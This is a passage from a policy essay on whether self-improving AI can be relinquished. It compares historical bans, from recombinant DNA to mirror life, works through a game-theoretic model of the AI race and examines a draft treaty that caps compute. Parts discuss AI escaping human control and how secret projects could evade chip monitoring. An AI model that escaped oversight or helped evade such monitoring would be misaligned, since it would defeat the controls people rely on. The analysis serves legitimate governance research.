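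For AI, Hughes thought that looking for a research "facility" would be pointless, and that monitoring would have to extend throughout the world's information systems. That was reasonable in 2007, when a promising AI program might have run on an ordinary computer. The most capable systems now need large data centres, which are much easier to find. He could still be right if better algorithms greatly reduce the hardware they need. On the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he also proposed detectors for independent machine minds, and enhancements to help people compete with them. Some of the detectors might themselves be machine minds, so people would have to trust those first.

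### McKibben, and Yudkowsky's change of mind

The environmental writer Bill McKibben also defended relinquishment in *Enough* (2003), mainly because he feared that the new technologies would make life meaningless even if they worked, whereas Joy feared that they would kill people. He accepted gene therapy for people who are already ill, but opposed altering embryos to give children better abilities. He thought a runner whose parents had bought her genes for endurance could never know whether an achievement was really hers. He extended the argument to nanotechnology and robotics, and said that people in rich countries already had enough.

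Kurzweil replied that this overlooks the suffering that remains. The reply is persuasive about medicine, though McKibben had allowed for treating disease. McKibben's argument depends on a view of human life that many people don't share, and a society could reject that view and still fear an uncontrollable machine.

Yudkowsky came to support giving up superintelligence in particular, although in 2001 he had expected relinquishment to do harm. He spent many years working on how to make an intelligence explosion safe, but by 2023 he was calling for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that the first superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

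Yudkowsky concluded that companies were going to build superintelligence long before anyone knew how to design it safely, not that safe design was impossible in principle. His programme had assumed that designers would understand the system well enough to choose its goals. But developers succeeded with the poorly understood neural networks he had feared, and the research on stable goals gave them no method they could use. He and Soares also think a safe design would have to work on the first try, because a failure in the first system able to kill everyone would leave nobody to learn from it.

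They want an international treaty that puts large collections of advanced chips under supervision and prohibits research into more powerful AI methods. They don't ask anyone to give up genetics or nanotechnology, and they see some hope in increasing human intelligence so that future researchers can solve the problem. McKibben would have opposed at least the genetic means of doing this.

A prominent advocate's change of mind does not prove that the new view is correct. Yudkowsky's certainty of disaster goes well beyond the evidence, since current models follow instructions and grasp human values better than many people once expected. But his reasons show a weakness in the case for safe design, because a safe design does little good if the leading companies don't use it.

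### What remains if people give up only self-improving AI

Kurzweil's question about the right level of relinquishment also applies to AI. The strictest rule would forbid AI systems to do any AI research, so thousands of researchers would lose tools they already use. A looser rule, like the red line that scientists proposed in 2024, would allow AI systems to assist but require human approval for each successor. Yudkowsky and Soares want a rule that forbids superintelligence however people build it. Such a rule needs a sign of danger that inspectors can measure before the system exists, such as the amount of computing power.

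The earlier replies were mostly aimed at something much broader than any of these rules.

| Reply | Against giving up whole fields | Against giving up only self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients would lose treatments | Strong, since medicine depends on the fields | Weaker, since existing AI could still help doctors, though some cures might come later |
| Nobody can separate good uses from bad | Strong | Still strong, since a system that programs well can also help with AI research |
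| Work would go underground | Strong where knowledge is enough | Weaker while the work needs large data centres |
| Nobody can foresee the effects | Fairly strong, since there are so many possible uses | Weaker, since the rule targets one process with a known danger |
| Society will adapt | Some support from nuclear power and modified crops | Weaker if systems improve faster than institutions can respond |
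| Open societies need the lead | Fairly strong for defence against disease | Strong only if the leader can control what it builds |
| Regulation is better than a ban | Strong, since it preserves many safe uses | Depends on whether regulators can recognize a safe system |

The argument from lost benefits changes the most. Kurzweil's cancer patients would keep the drugs that biotechnologists develop and the AI tools that help find them, but they would lose whatever a much more capable successor might have discovered. For someone dying now, that could still be a great loss, though far smaller than losing biotechnology itself.

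Separating permitted uses from forbidden ones remains about as hard. A company could comply with a rule against self-improvement and still have its system write faster software for training models, calling the work ordinary engineering. Fine-grained relinquishment is attractive because it gives up so little, but it requires inspectors to distinguish activities that look almost the same. A limit on large training runs would be easier to check, though it would also stop some harmless systems.

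Regulation can also have the same effect as relinquishment. If a regulator must approve every successor, and refuses until a developer can show that it is safe, the rule is a ban for as long as nobody can show this. Hughes's regulation would then stop the same work as Joy's relinquishment, but developers would know what evidence could end the ban.

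## Have dangerous technologies been given up before?

Molecular biologists tried a ban of this kind in the 1970s, and it lasted about seven months. They had just learned to make recombinant DNA by joining genes from different organisms, and some feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and cause cancer. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments. The following February about 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, but that a few experiments should stay off limits. The US government issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as no harm appeared. Historians know of no clear breach of the pause, though some researchers later broke the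 rules that replaced it.

The pause was a small sacrifice for the few people involved, who mostly knew one another and expected to go back to work soon. They ended it before anyone had shown that the experiments were safe, relying on containment, including bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The reassuring evidence came later. A company deciding whether to let an AI system train its successor can't go ahead and wait for such evidence if the first failure might be irreversible.

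Asilomar is also weak evidence against the claim that nobody can stop a technology, because the biologists never meant to give theirs up. Sotala and Yampolskiy made a narrower claim, that people have never permanently given up a general-purpose technology like AI. Weapons are a harder test than Asilomar because states expect rivals to gain from whatever they give up, but Joy still drew encouragement from the weapons cases.

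### Biological and nuclear weapons

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons, but does not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate it and then secretly enlarged its own programme, partly behind a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992. South Africa also worked on biological weapons in secret in the 1980s, according to an article in Think Global Health.

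For its first 17 years, the ban did not restrain the country with the largest programme. The United States found it fairly easy to comply because it already had nuclear weapons and many of its officers doubted that germs were much use in war.

Nobody has persuaded the nuclear powers to give up nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control atomic energy and America would then dispose of its bombs. The Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites an argument that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. The review also concludes that a new technology can briefly make radical proposals politically possible, though most of them still fail.

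More modest limits worked better. Under a treaty of 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, where other countries could detect the radioactivity, but continued testing underground. France and China did not join and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. No country has tested there since. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

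In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade, but only nine have them today. Matthijs Maas, who studies law and AI governance, writes in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that states abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had undertaken or considered. Given the nine countries now armed, the share abandoned is between 71 and 76 per cent. Many of the states that gave up their programmes could rely instead on an ally with nuclear weapons that had promised to defend them.

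### Cloned and edited babies

After scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, many governments banned using cloning to make human babies. Members of the United Nations could not agree on a treaty and in 2005 adopted a non-binding declaration instead. Even so, nobody has credibly shown that a cloned human baby exists. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) points out that countries barely pursue human cloning or genetic enhancement, although either might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to hold back.

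One researcher broke the related rule against editing embryos that will become children. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had altered in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. A third child followed, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The rule and the near-universal condemnation seem to have discouraged imitators, but the authorities acted only after he had announced the births. Several foreign scientists had known something of his plans, and none made them public, although Joy's code of conduct for scientists would have required it.

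Most couples who fear passing on a disease can screen their embryos instead, so the rule costs them little.

### Mirror life

The most recent case comes closest to what Joy wanted, because scientists acted before anyone could build what they feared. Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of hands. All known life makes its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned that immune systems might fail to recognize such an organism and that few predators could consume it, so it might spread through many ecosystems and kill a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. Most of the 38 authors had at first doubted the danger, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves.

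Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody create a mirror organism, even one with built-in safeguards, because removing the safeguards from an existing organism would be fairly easy. They would also stop anyone from producing a full mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They would allow research on individual mirror molecules, some of which may become drugs, to continue without new restrictions. Chemists can make those molecules without a living mirror cell, so the group considers the benefits of mirror bacteria too small to justify the risk. Kurzweil could have accepted this proposal as fine-grained relinquishment.

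Think Global Health reports that after a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that the risks are not severe. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation has said it will not fund attempts to create it, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Mirror life’*. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that by early 2026 the scientists behind the warning believed nobody was still trying to make mirror bacteria. But the biologist Andrew Ellington doubts the danger and the need to raise the alarm so early, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

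So far the restraint is almost entirely voluntary. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues note in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) that some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell, and that some scientists may go ahead despite the warnings. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees voluntary commitments and a code of conduct as a step towards stronger government action, but in October 2026 The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* was still calling for global rules. Mirror bacteria are probably one to three decades away, so nobody has yet had to turn down a finished product. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, John Glass, who co-wrote the warning, imagines that a drug company will one day promise to build mirror life and keep it contained.

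### How much temptation have people resisted?

Mirror life was easy to forgo because it offered so little. AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, looks for harder cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. In these cases, somebody could have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because of harm to others. The group's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarizes the first three cases.

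One technology that has been held back is geoengineering, which here means putting particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. It might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, yet climate scientists and activists have blocked even small experiments. Another is nuclear power. Italy banned it, and American safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build. A third is the challenge trial, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but ethics boards rarely allow them. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that between 100,000 and a million people died as a result.

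These large sums are evidence against the idea that people always pursue big financial gains. But AI Impacts doubts whether anyone could have captured most of the value, and an opportunity worth a trillion dollars to the world may be worth very little to the people deciding whether to pursue it. A cooler planet benefits everybody, so no company could charge for it, and Pfizer would not have sold many more doses by finishing a month sooner.

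The taboo on geoengineering research was also fragile. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke it in 2006, papers on the subject increased more than twentyfold within two years. Nuclear power suggests that rules can have a more lasting effect. Because companies built fewer plants, engineers learned less about building them cheaply, so the plants stayed expensive and even fewer companies wanted them.

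Grace concludes more broadly from cases like these that economic forces are weaker than people think. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year and nobody was trying to hold penicillin back. Her examples also show that restraint can be a mistake. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

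### Where self-improving AI fits

The table compares the cases on five features that should affect whether people hold back. The entries are rough judgements.

| Technology | Expected profit or military gain | Capable actors | Visibility of a breach | Substitute | Harm seen before the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | High, but some years off | Few laboratories at first | Fairly high, in a small field that published its work | Weakened bacteria, which let work resume | No |
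| Biological weapons | Doubtful for states with nuclear weapons | Many states | Low | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Some, in the Second World War |
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | A few dozen states | High for tests and large plants | An ally's protection | Yes, at Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| Cloned or edited babies | Modest | Many laboratories and clinics | Low until somebody announces a birth | Embryo screening | Mostly in animals |
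| Mirror life | Small | None yet | Low | Chemical synthesis of mirror molecules | No |
| Self-improving AI | Very high, with income along the way | A handful of companies, perhaps many more later | Disputed | Disputed | Some incidents, but no catastrophe |

The expected gain from self-improving AI is the biggest obstacle to stopping it. Maas observes that technologies were easier to abandon when they needed long development with no profitable product along the way, or when they belonged to a single institution. Neither is true of AI, since companies sell each generation of models and use the income to train the next. AI Impacts also expects developers to capture the value of AI more easily than anyone could with nuclear power or geoengineering.

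The number of actors is more encouraging for now. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that most frontier development takes place in the United States, so a single government could pause much of it. Far more states have had the means to build nuclear weapons.

People disagree most about how visible AI development is. A large data centre is easier to find than a germ laboratory, which makes AI seem more like nuclear weapons. But finding the chips does not show what they are being used for, and AI Impacts points out that training an AI system may look much like updating a search engine. Algorithms are even harder to detect. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a training run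 that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 of them in five years and two in ten. AI would then be more like germline editing, where anybody with a modest laboratory could break the rule unnoticed. The trend might not last, especially if governments also restricted the research behind it.

Whether there is a substitute depends on what people want from the technology. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a plan that would let everyone keep running existing AI systems, since these are not catastrophically dangerous. That might satisfy a hospital, but it would not satisfy a government that wants a decisive lead over its rivals or a company whose investors expect superintelligence.

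AI systems under test acted on real outside computers in 2026, but AI has not caused harm comparable to Hiroshima. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) warns that leaders may take no substantial steps until AI is very advanced and has already done substantial harm. Even a disaster might not lead to a sensible rule. AI Impacts notes that much of the public saw Chernobyl as a reason to abolish nuclear power rather than to design better reactors.

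The five features leave out how much harm one violation of a ban could do. One extra nuclear power plant adds roughly one plant's worth of risk, whereas a single self-improving system might endanger everyone. Suppose five developers could each build such a system, and each independently has a 75 per cent chance of holding back, close to the share of nuclear weapons programmes that states abandoned. The chance that all five hold back is 24 per cent. In practice their choices would not be independent, because each would find it easier to stop if the others did, which is why countries sign treaties.

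### The cases nobody remembers

People who judge from memory will probably underestimate how often dangerous technologies have been given up. They remember the weapons that states built and the treaties that failed better than the projects that were abandoned. Few have heard, for example, that Edward Teller, who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, planned one about 670,000 times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Maas argues that people also tend to assume in hindsight that an abandoned technology could never have worked. He has gathered about 160 candidate cases of delay or restraint, though he says many need much more study.

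Some of the technologies that were given up didn't work well enough or had no use. The military had no need for Teller's bomb. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to a belief that petrol engines were more masculine, but the batteries of the time were also poor. He also cites DARPA, the American defence research agency, which in the early 1990s dropped a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. Disappointing results explain that decision better than fear does, and other people eventually built the machines.

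Grace would not exclude useless technologies from the comparison. If a superintelligence would probably destroy its makers along with everyone else, it is worse than useless to them, and only a mistake could lead them to build it. This is a good reply to the claim that economic pressure makes superintelligence inevitable. But companies are building more capable systems because they expect to control them, and people who disagree about the danger will also disagree about whether the technology is useless.

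Other gaps in the record make restraint look more successful than it was. Well-hidden breaches go unrecorded, and outsiders might have gone on believing that the Soviet Union had given up biological weapons if nobody had defected. Researchers who collect cases of restraint also don't count all the technologies that people feared and built anyway. Their cases can refute the claim that nobody ever holds back, but we can't use them to estimate how often people do.

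### Pauses, narrow bans and permanent bans

Short pauses are possible when the people doing the work agree to them and can see how they will end. The biologists of 1974 had both advantages, so their few months of restraint are weak evidence that a pause could last decades. AI companies could probably manage a pause of similar length, but they would find it much harder to agree on when to resume, because nobody has an equivalent of the weakened bacteria that made the biologists' experiments safer.

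Narrow bans have the best record. Countries stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere but could still test underground, and the ban on cloning babies still let fertility doctors do nearly everything else they wanted. Such bans last when they take away little that people value. A ban on self-improving AI would also be narrow, but it may forbid the part of the technology that is most valuable to the companies that would have to obey it.

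The bans meant to be permanent are too recent for us to know whether they will last. The ban on biological weapons has been in force for 51 years, and a leading member was violating it for a third of that time. States have limited the spread of nuclear weapons far better than Kennedy expected, under a treaty that lets five countries keep theirs. These bans have probably saved many lives, even though they are incomplete. This record is somewhat encouraging if self-improving AI only needs to be delayed or kept to a few closely watched projects. But no precedent shows that states can prevent a technology this profitable and useful to armies from being built anywhere.

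## Would a ban hold if some refused to join?

A ban on self-improving AI might not survive a single violation, because a system that escapes control in one country could harm all the others. By contrast, the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons survived North Korea's withdrawal, and the rule against editing embryos survived He Jiankui's violation. Vinge thought banning such AI would only determine who got it first.

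Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM* quotes an interview about Joy's essay in which Ralph Merkle, who designed the broadcast architecture that Kurzweil admired, argued that relinquishment is useless unless it is 100 per cent effective. If it is 99.99 per cent effective, he argued, the 0.01 per cent who ignore it will develop the technology, and the most responsible people will have dropped out.

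Merkle's percentages leave out what the remaining people need to succeed. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and 0.01 per cent of them is seven. Seven people could do terrible harm if knowledge is enough, as Joy feared with engineered plagues, but they can't do much if they need 100,000 specialized chips and nobody sells them any. A ban can work without persuading everybody, as long as it keeps the holdouts from getting enough of something they need.

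Bostrom's technological completion conjecture holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that is technologically possible. If so, a ban on superintelligence would have to last as long as science does. But the conjecture sets no date, so it is consistent with a ban that lasts 40 years and then fails, which might give researchers enough time to learn how to build superintelligence safely. Bostrom concludes that people should try to influence the order in which technologies arrive.

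### Who has to cooperate?

In his 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky sorted plans by how much cooperation they need. Some need everyone, so a small group can defeat them by refusing. Others need a majority, such as most voters in a country or most members of the United Nations. The least demanding need only one group with enough talent, money and determination to do a particular job. He thought plans that need everyone were unworkable, and that winning over a majority was sometimes possible but usually took decades.

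A ban that depends on goodwill needs everyone to join. Supporters of a ban now describe one that needs only most of the powerful states to join, provided they can make the others comply.

Much of the appeal of safe design is that one group seems able to do it alone, but this works only if the group's system then protects everybody from the unsafe systems that other people build. That would take a large lead, which Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion to provide and Hanson did not. Without that lead, nearly every developer would have to adopt the safe design, and persuading them could be as hard as enforcing a ban. Yudkowsky later came to support a treaty, so he now relies on the slower kind of plan, which needs broad cooperation, even though he believes little time is left.

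### Conitzer's game

Some people at the AI safety event that Conitzer attended in October 2026 described the race as a prisoner's dilemma, but others disagreed. He worked out what determines whether it is one.

Two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Going ahead is worth 1 to the player who does it and nothing to the other. Each attempt also does expected damage r to each player. If a disaster would be 20 times as bad as the benefit is good, and each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of causing one, r is 2. Conitzer first assumes that the risks add up, so two attempts do expected damage 2r to each player.

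| | B goes ahead | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A goes ahead | Each gets 1 − 2r | A gets 1 − r, B gets −r |
| A holds back | A gets −r, B gets 1 − r | Each gets 0 |

Whatever B does, going ahead brings A a benefit of 1 and further damage of r. A therefore does better by going ahead if r is below 1 and by holding back if r is above 1. The same is true of B. If both go ahead, each ends up with 1 − 2r, which is less than zero when r is above 1/2. This gives three cases:

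- **r below 1/2:** both go ahead, and both gain.
- **r between 1/2 and 1:** both go ahead, and both lose. This is the prisoner's dilemma. At r = 3/4, each ends up with −1/2 and could have had 0.
- **r above 1:** both hold back out of self-interest. At r = 3/2, a player who went ahead alone would get −1/2.

So the race is a prisoner's dilemma only for players who think the danger lies within a fairly narrow range. Most people at the event thought r was far higher than 3/2. If the players agreed and the risks added together, both would stop without a treaty.

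Conitzer then supposes that the risks don't add up. Perhaps the same unsolved problem affects every attempt, so either all of them end in disaster or none does. If both players go ahead, each now gets 1 − r. Suppose r is 3/2. If B holds back, A should too, since going ahead would bring −1/2. But if B goes ahead, A is already exposed to all the danger, and gets −1/2 by joining in or −3/2 by holding back. Both holding back and both going ahead are therefore equilibria, meaning that neither player can do better by changing course alone.

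He compares this with two neighbours in a duplex house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles. If it is flammable and either neighbour lights a candle, the whole house burns down with everything they own. Neither would light a candle if they lived there alone. But if one is going to light a candle anyway, the other loses nothing more by lighting one too.

Conitzer finds it crazy that two people would light the candles when they could both leave them unlit. His best explanation is habit. They used to light tiny candles that gave off little heat, and they expect each other to continue now that only large ones are available. Similarly, AI companies grew used to everyone pushing ahead when the systems were less dangerous. This is a hopeful account of the race, because to stop it the players would only have to change what they expect of each other.

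### When a second attempt adds some risk

Conitzer thinks the right model is probably somewhere between these extremes, though he doesn't work it out. The following extension is not in his paper. Suppose that two attempts together cost each player (1 + s)r, where s is 1 if the risks add up fully and 0 if they don't add up at all. When B goes ahead, A gets 1 − (1 + s)r by joining in and −r by holding back. Joining in is better only if

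s × r < 1

Once s × r exceeds 1, it is no longer an equilibrium for both players to go ahead. If r is also above 1, each player does best by holding back, no matter what the other does.

| s | Both go ahead and gain | Prisoner's dilemma | Both outcomes are equilibria | Each holds back regardless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | Never | Above 1 |
| 0.5 | r below 0.67 | 0.67 to 1 | 1 to 2 | Above 2 |
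| 0.1 | r below 0.91 | 0.91 to 1 | 1 to 10 | Above 10 |
| 0 | r below 1 | Never | Above 1 | Never |

The excuse that somebody else will do it anyway therefore works only if a second attempt adds very little danger. If each attempt independently has a 10 per cent chance of destroying everything, s is 0.9, and a player should refuse to join in once r exceeds about 1.1. Companies that use similar methods probably share many faults, which would make s smaller. But the more dangerous a player thinks the technology is, the smaller s must be to justify joining in. A player who puts r at 50 should hold back even if a second attempt would increase the danger by only 3 per cent.

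A company might answer that its attempt would reduce the danger, because it is more careful than its rival and could prevent the rival's disaster. In the model, s would then be negative, and the company should join in. This case for safe design by one group fails if the company is less careful than it believes or arrives too late.

### What the game leaves out

Real players disagree about r, unlike the two in the game. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first to build superintelligence will keep control of it and gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Those who hold the "extinction doctrine" expect equally fast progress but think humanity will lose control.

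A government that accepts the dominance doctrine will put r low. It will also fear being left behind, but Conitzer's game includes no loss from that beyond the damage r. Suppose we add a loss of L for a player who holds back while the other goes ahead. Joining in is then better whenever s × r is below 1 + L. With s at 0.5 and L at 4, a player holds back whatever the other does only if r is above 10, instead of 2. Both holding back is still an equilibrium for any r above 1, because neither player is then left behind. Fear of losing therefore gives each side a reason to want a ban it can check, but makes it less willing to hold back without one.

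Suppose that A puts r at 0.5, B puts it at 3, and s is 0.2. A goes ahead whatever B does. B thinks this is a serious mistake but joins in because s × r is only 0.6 by its own estimate. B would have stopped if A had. A estimates that it would gain 0.5 by breaking a mutual ban, so the expected penalty must be larger than 0.5 to deter it. If inspectors would catch a violation one time in four, the penalty must be worth more than 2. If they would catch it nine times in ten, about 0.6 is enough. Better inspection can therefore make up for weaker punishment, which matters when the violator is too powerful to punish severely.

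The game also has only two players. With a dozen developers and a small s, a single developer that goes ahead regardless gives all the others the same excuse. And the game treats self-improvement as a yes-or-no decision. Conitzer admits that real projects may involve no such clear decision, though people could create one by agreeing on a red line.

### From a statement to a treaty

In October 2025 tens of thousands of people, including many researchers and public figures, signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would end only once scientists broadly agreed that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported going ahead. This would be a pause of unknown length. The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree, which countries' publics would have to approve,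 or how the prohibition would be enforced.

Some people had already tried to write a ban in legal language. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drew on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons to draft a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a much more detailed draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The agreement measures the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs, and computing capacity in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

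| Subject | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| New models | No training run above 10^24 FLOP |
| Further training of existing models | No run above 10^23 FLOP |
| Training runs above 10^22 FLOP but within these limits | Advance report, approved methods only, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Chips outside monitored sites | No cluster larger than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 |
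| Register of larger clusters | Due within 120 days and updated at least every 90 days |
| Inspections of suspected sites | Access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country |

These limits are well below the amount of computation companies already use. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above the proposed limit. People could keep using existing models, and the authority could allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. The drafters, who call their numbers best guesses, set the limit low because nobody can predict how much computation a dangerous system will need, and because better algorithms will get more out of the same amount.

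Which countries join matters more than the exact numbers. The MIRI team estimates that if the United States paused alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped and everyone else continued, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. That would be too short for research that might take decades, so the draft tries to bring in all countries and restrain those that stay out.

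Members could keep and buy AI chips under supervision, while countries that stayed out would normally get neither the chips nor the equipment to make them. This would give a hospital system or a software industry in a reluctant country a reason to press its government to join. Lack of access would also slow a holdout down, since building a chip industry from nothing could take a decade or more. A country that joined, collected chips and then left would be far more dangerous. To limit this risk, the draft treaty lets its executive council restrict chip production.

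If a country went ahead anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then use other means to disrupt the project. According to the draft, chips gathered in known places are easier to disable. The threat might be credible against a small state, but attacking a data centre in a nuclear-armed state could start the kind of war that arms control exists to prevent, and that state would know that others might hesitate to attack.

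The inspection rules have a similar weakness. The council must agree unanimously to order an inspection of a suspected site, and its first members would be the United States and China, the two countries most capable of cheating. Either could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. The draft only partly makes up for this by having both countries run their own intelligence operations and by offering asylum to whistleblowers, though a refusal would also look suspicious.

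### Watching chips and watching ideas

A treaty of this kind relies on chips because they are scarce, expensive and hard to make. Nvidia designs most AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Two or three firms dominate production of the special memory these processors need. Inspectors could count new chips at these few points and follow them to their destination.

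Existing chips are harder to find. The MIRI team thinks intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with about 10,000 H100s from their size, their electricity use and public records. It is unsure whether agencies could locate sites with 1,000, and thinks fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find.

Inspectors also have to know what the chips are doing. With the algorithms of 2025, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running one. An inspector could therefore fit slow cables that let a company run models for its customers but not train a large one. Inspectors could also rerun some of the company's declared work and compare the results. Monitoring devices built into the chips might eventually replace the inspectors, but the team expects secure versions to take two to five years to develop.

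None of this works for an algorithm, which a researcher can memorize and take elsewhere. Better algorithms also weaken the limits on chips. At present, 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10^24 FLOP, so a small group training in secret would be unlikely to get that far. But if the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, the same chips could reach the capability that now takes two years of training in eight months after one year, in less than three months after two, and in less than one month after three.

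To offer the same protection, the authority would have to lower the limit from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to one after two and a half. Eventually it would have to monitor ordinary home computers, which the MIRI team considers neither clearly possible nor desirable. Progress can also come suddenly. According to a 2024 estimate, the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of progress.

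The draft would therefore also ban or closely supervise research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered small clusters, and more efficient AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue if it did not make general systems more capable. Enforcement would involve interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, and American and Chinese auditors inside some organizations.

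The team estimates that about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies, and perhaps a few hundred of them are essential to the most advanced models. Governments could keep track of that many people. But tens of millions may have some technical knowledge of AI, and a few of them could pursue a new approach unnoticed on common hardware.

The research ban doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. If it halved the pace of algorithmic progress, so that a threefold gain took two years, the chip limit would take about five years to fall from 16 to one. A larger slowdown is plausible, since people working in secret would have few colleagues and no large computers for experiments. The best answer to Merkle is that the 0.01 per cent would therefore be much less productive than the field they left.

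Max More, in his essay for Extropy Institute, thought that enforcing a ban would turn a utopian fantasy into a "frightening dystopia". Governments that interview scientists about their ideas and monitor their jobs could abuse those powers. The MIRI team accepts this, but argues that superintelligence could put far more power into the hands of a few people. That argument is persuasive if superintelligence is close and somebody can control it. If it is several decades away, researchers would give up some freedom long before the danger arrived.

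The draft assumed in August 2025 that existing models were probably not capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so inspectors could concentrate on stopping new training. That assumption may no longer hold, because METR has since estimated that AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If existing models can help find better algorithms, letting everyone keep using them also lets secret projects use them for research. Inspectors would then have to check what people ask the models to do, which is much harder and more intrusive than checking whether a company is training a new model.

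### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China would have to lead such a treaty, and their talks are at a very early stage. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, in which the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for all AI, so the American name doesn't indicate any special concern about superintelligence.

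In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to use the dialogue to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen nine days later and, according to Bessent, agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

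None of this limits what either country may build. An incident channel might prevent an accident from becoming a war, but it can't show one side that the other has held back. Sharing test methods could do more to make a treaty possible, because two governments that run the same tests might come to agree about r. The MIRI draft suggests starting with transparency and trust-building measures, and the dialogue could become a first step of that kind.

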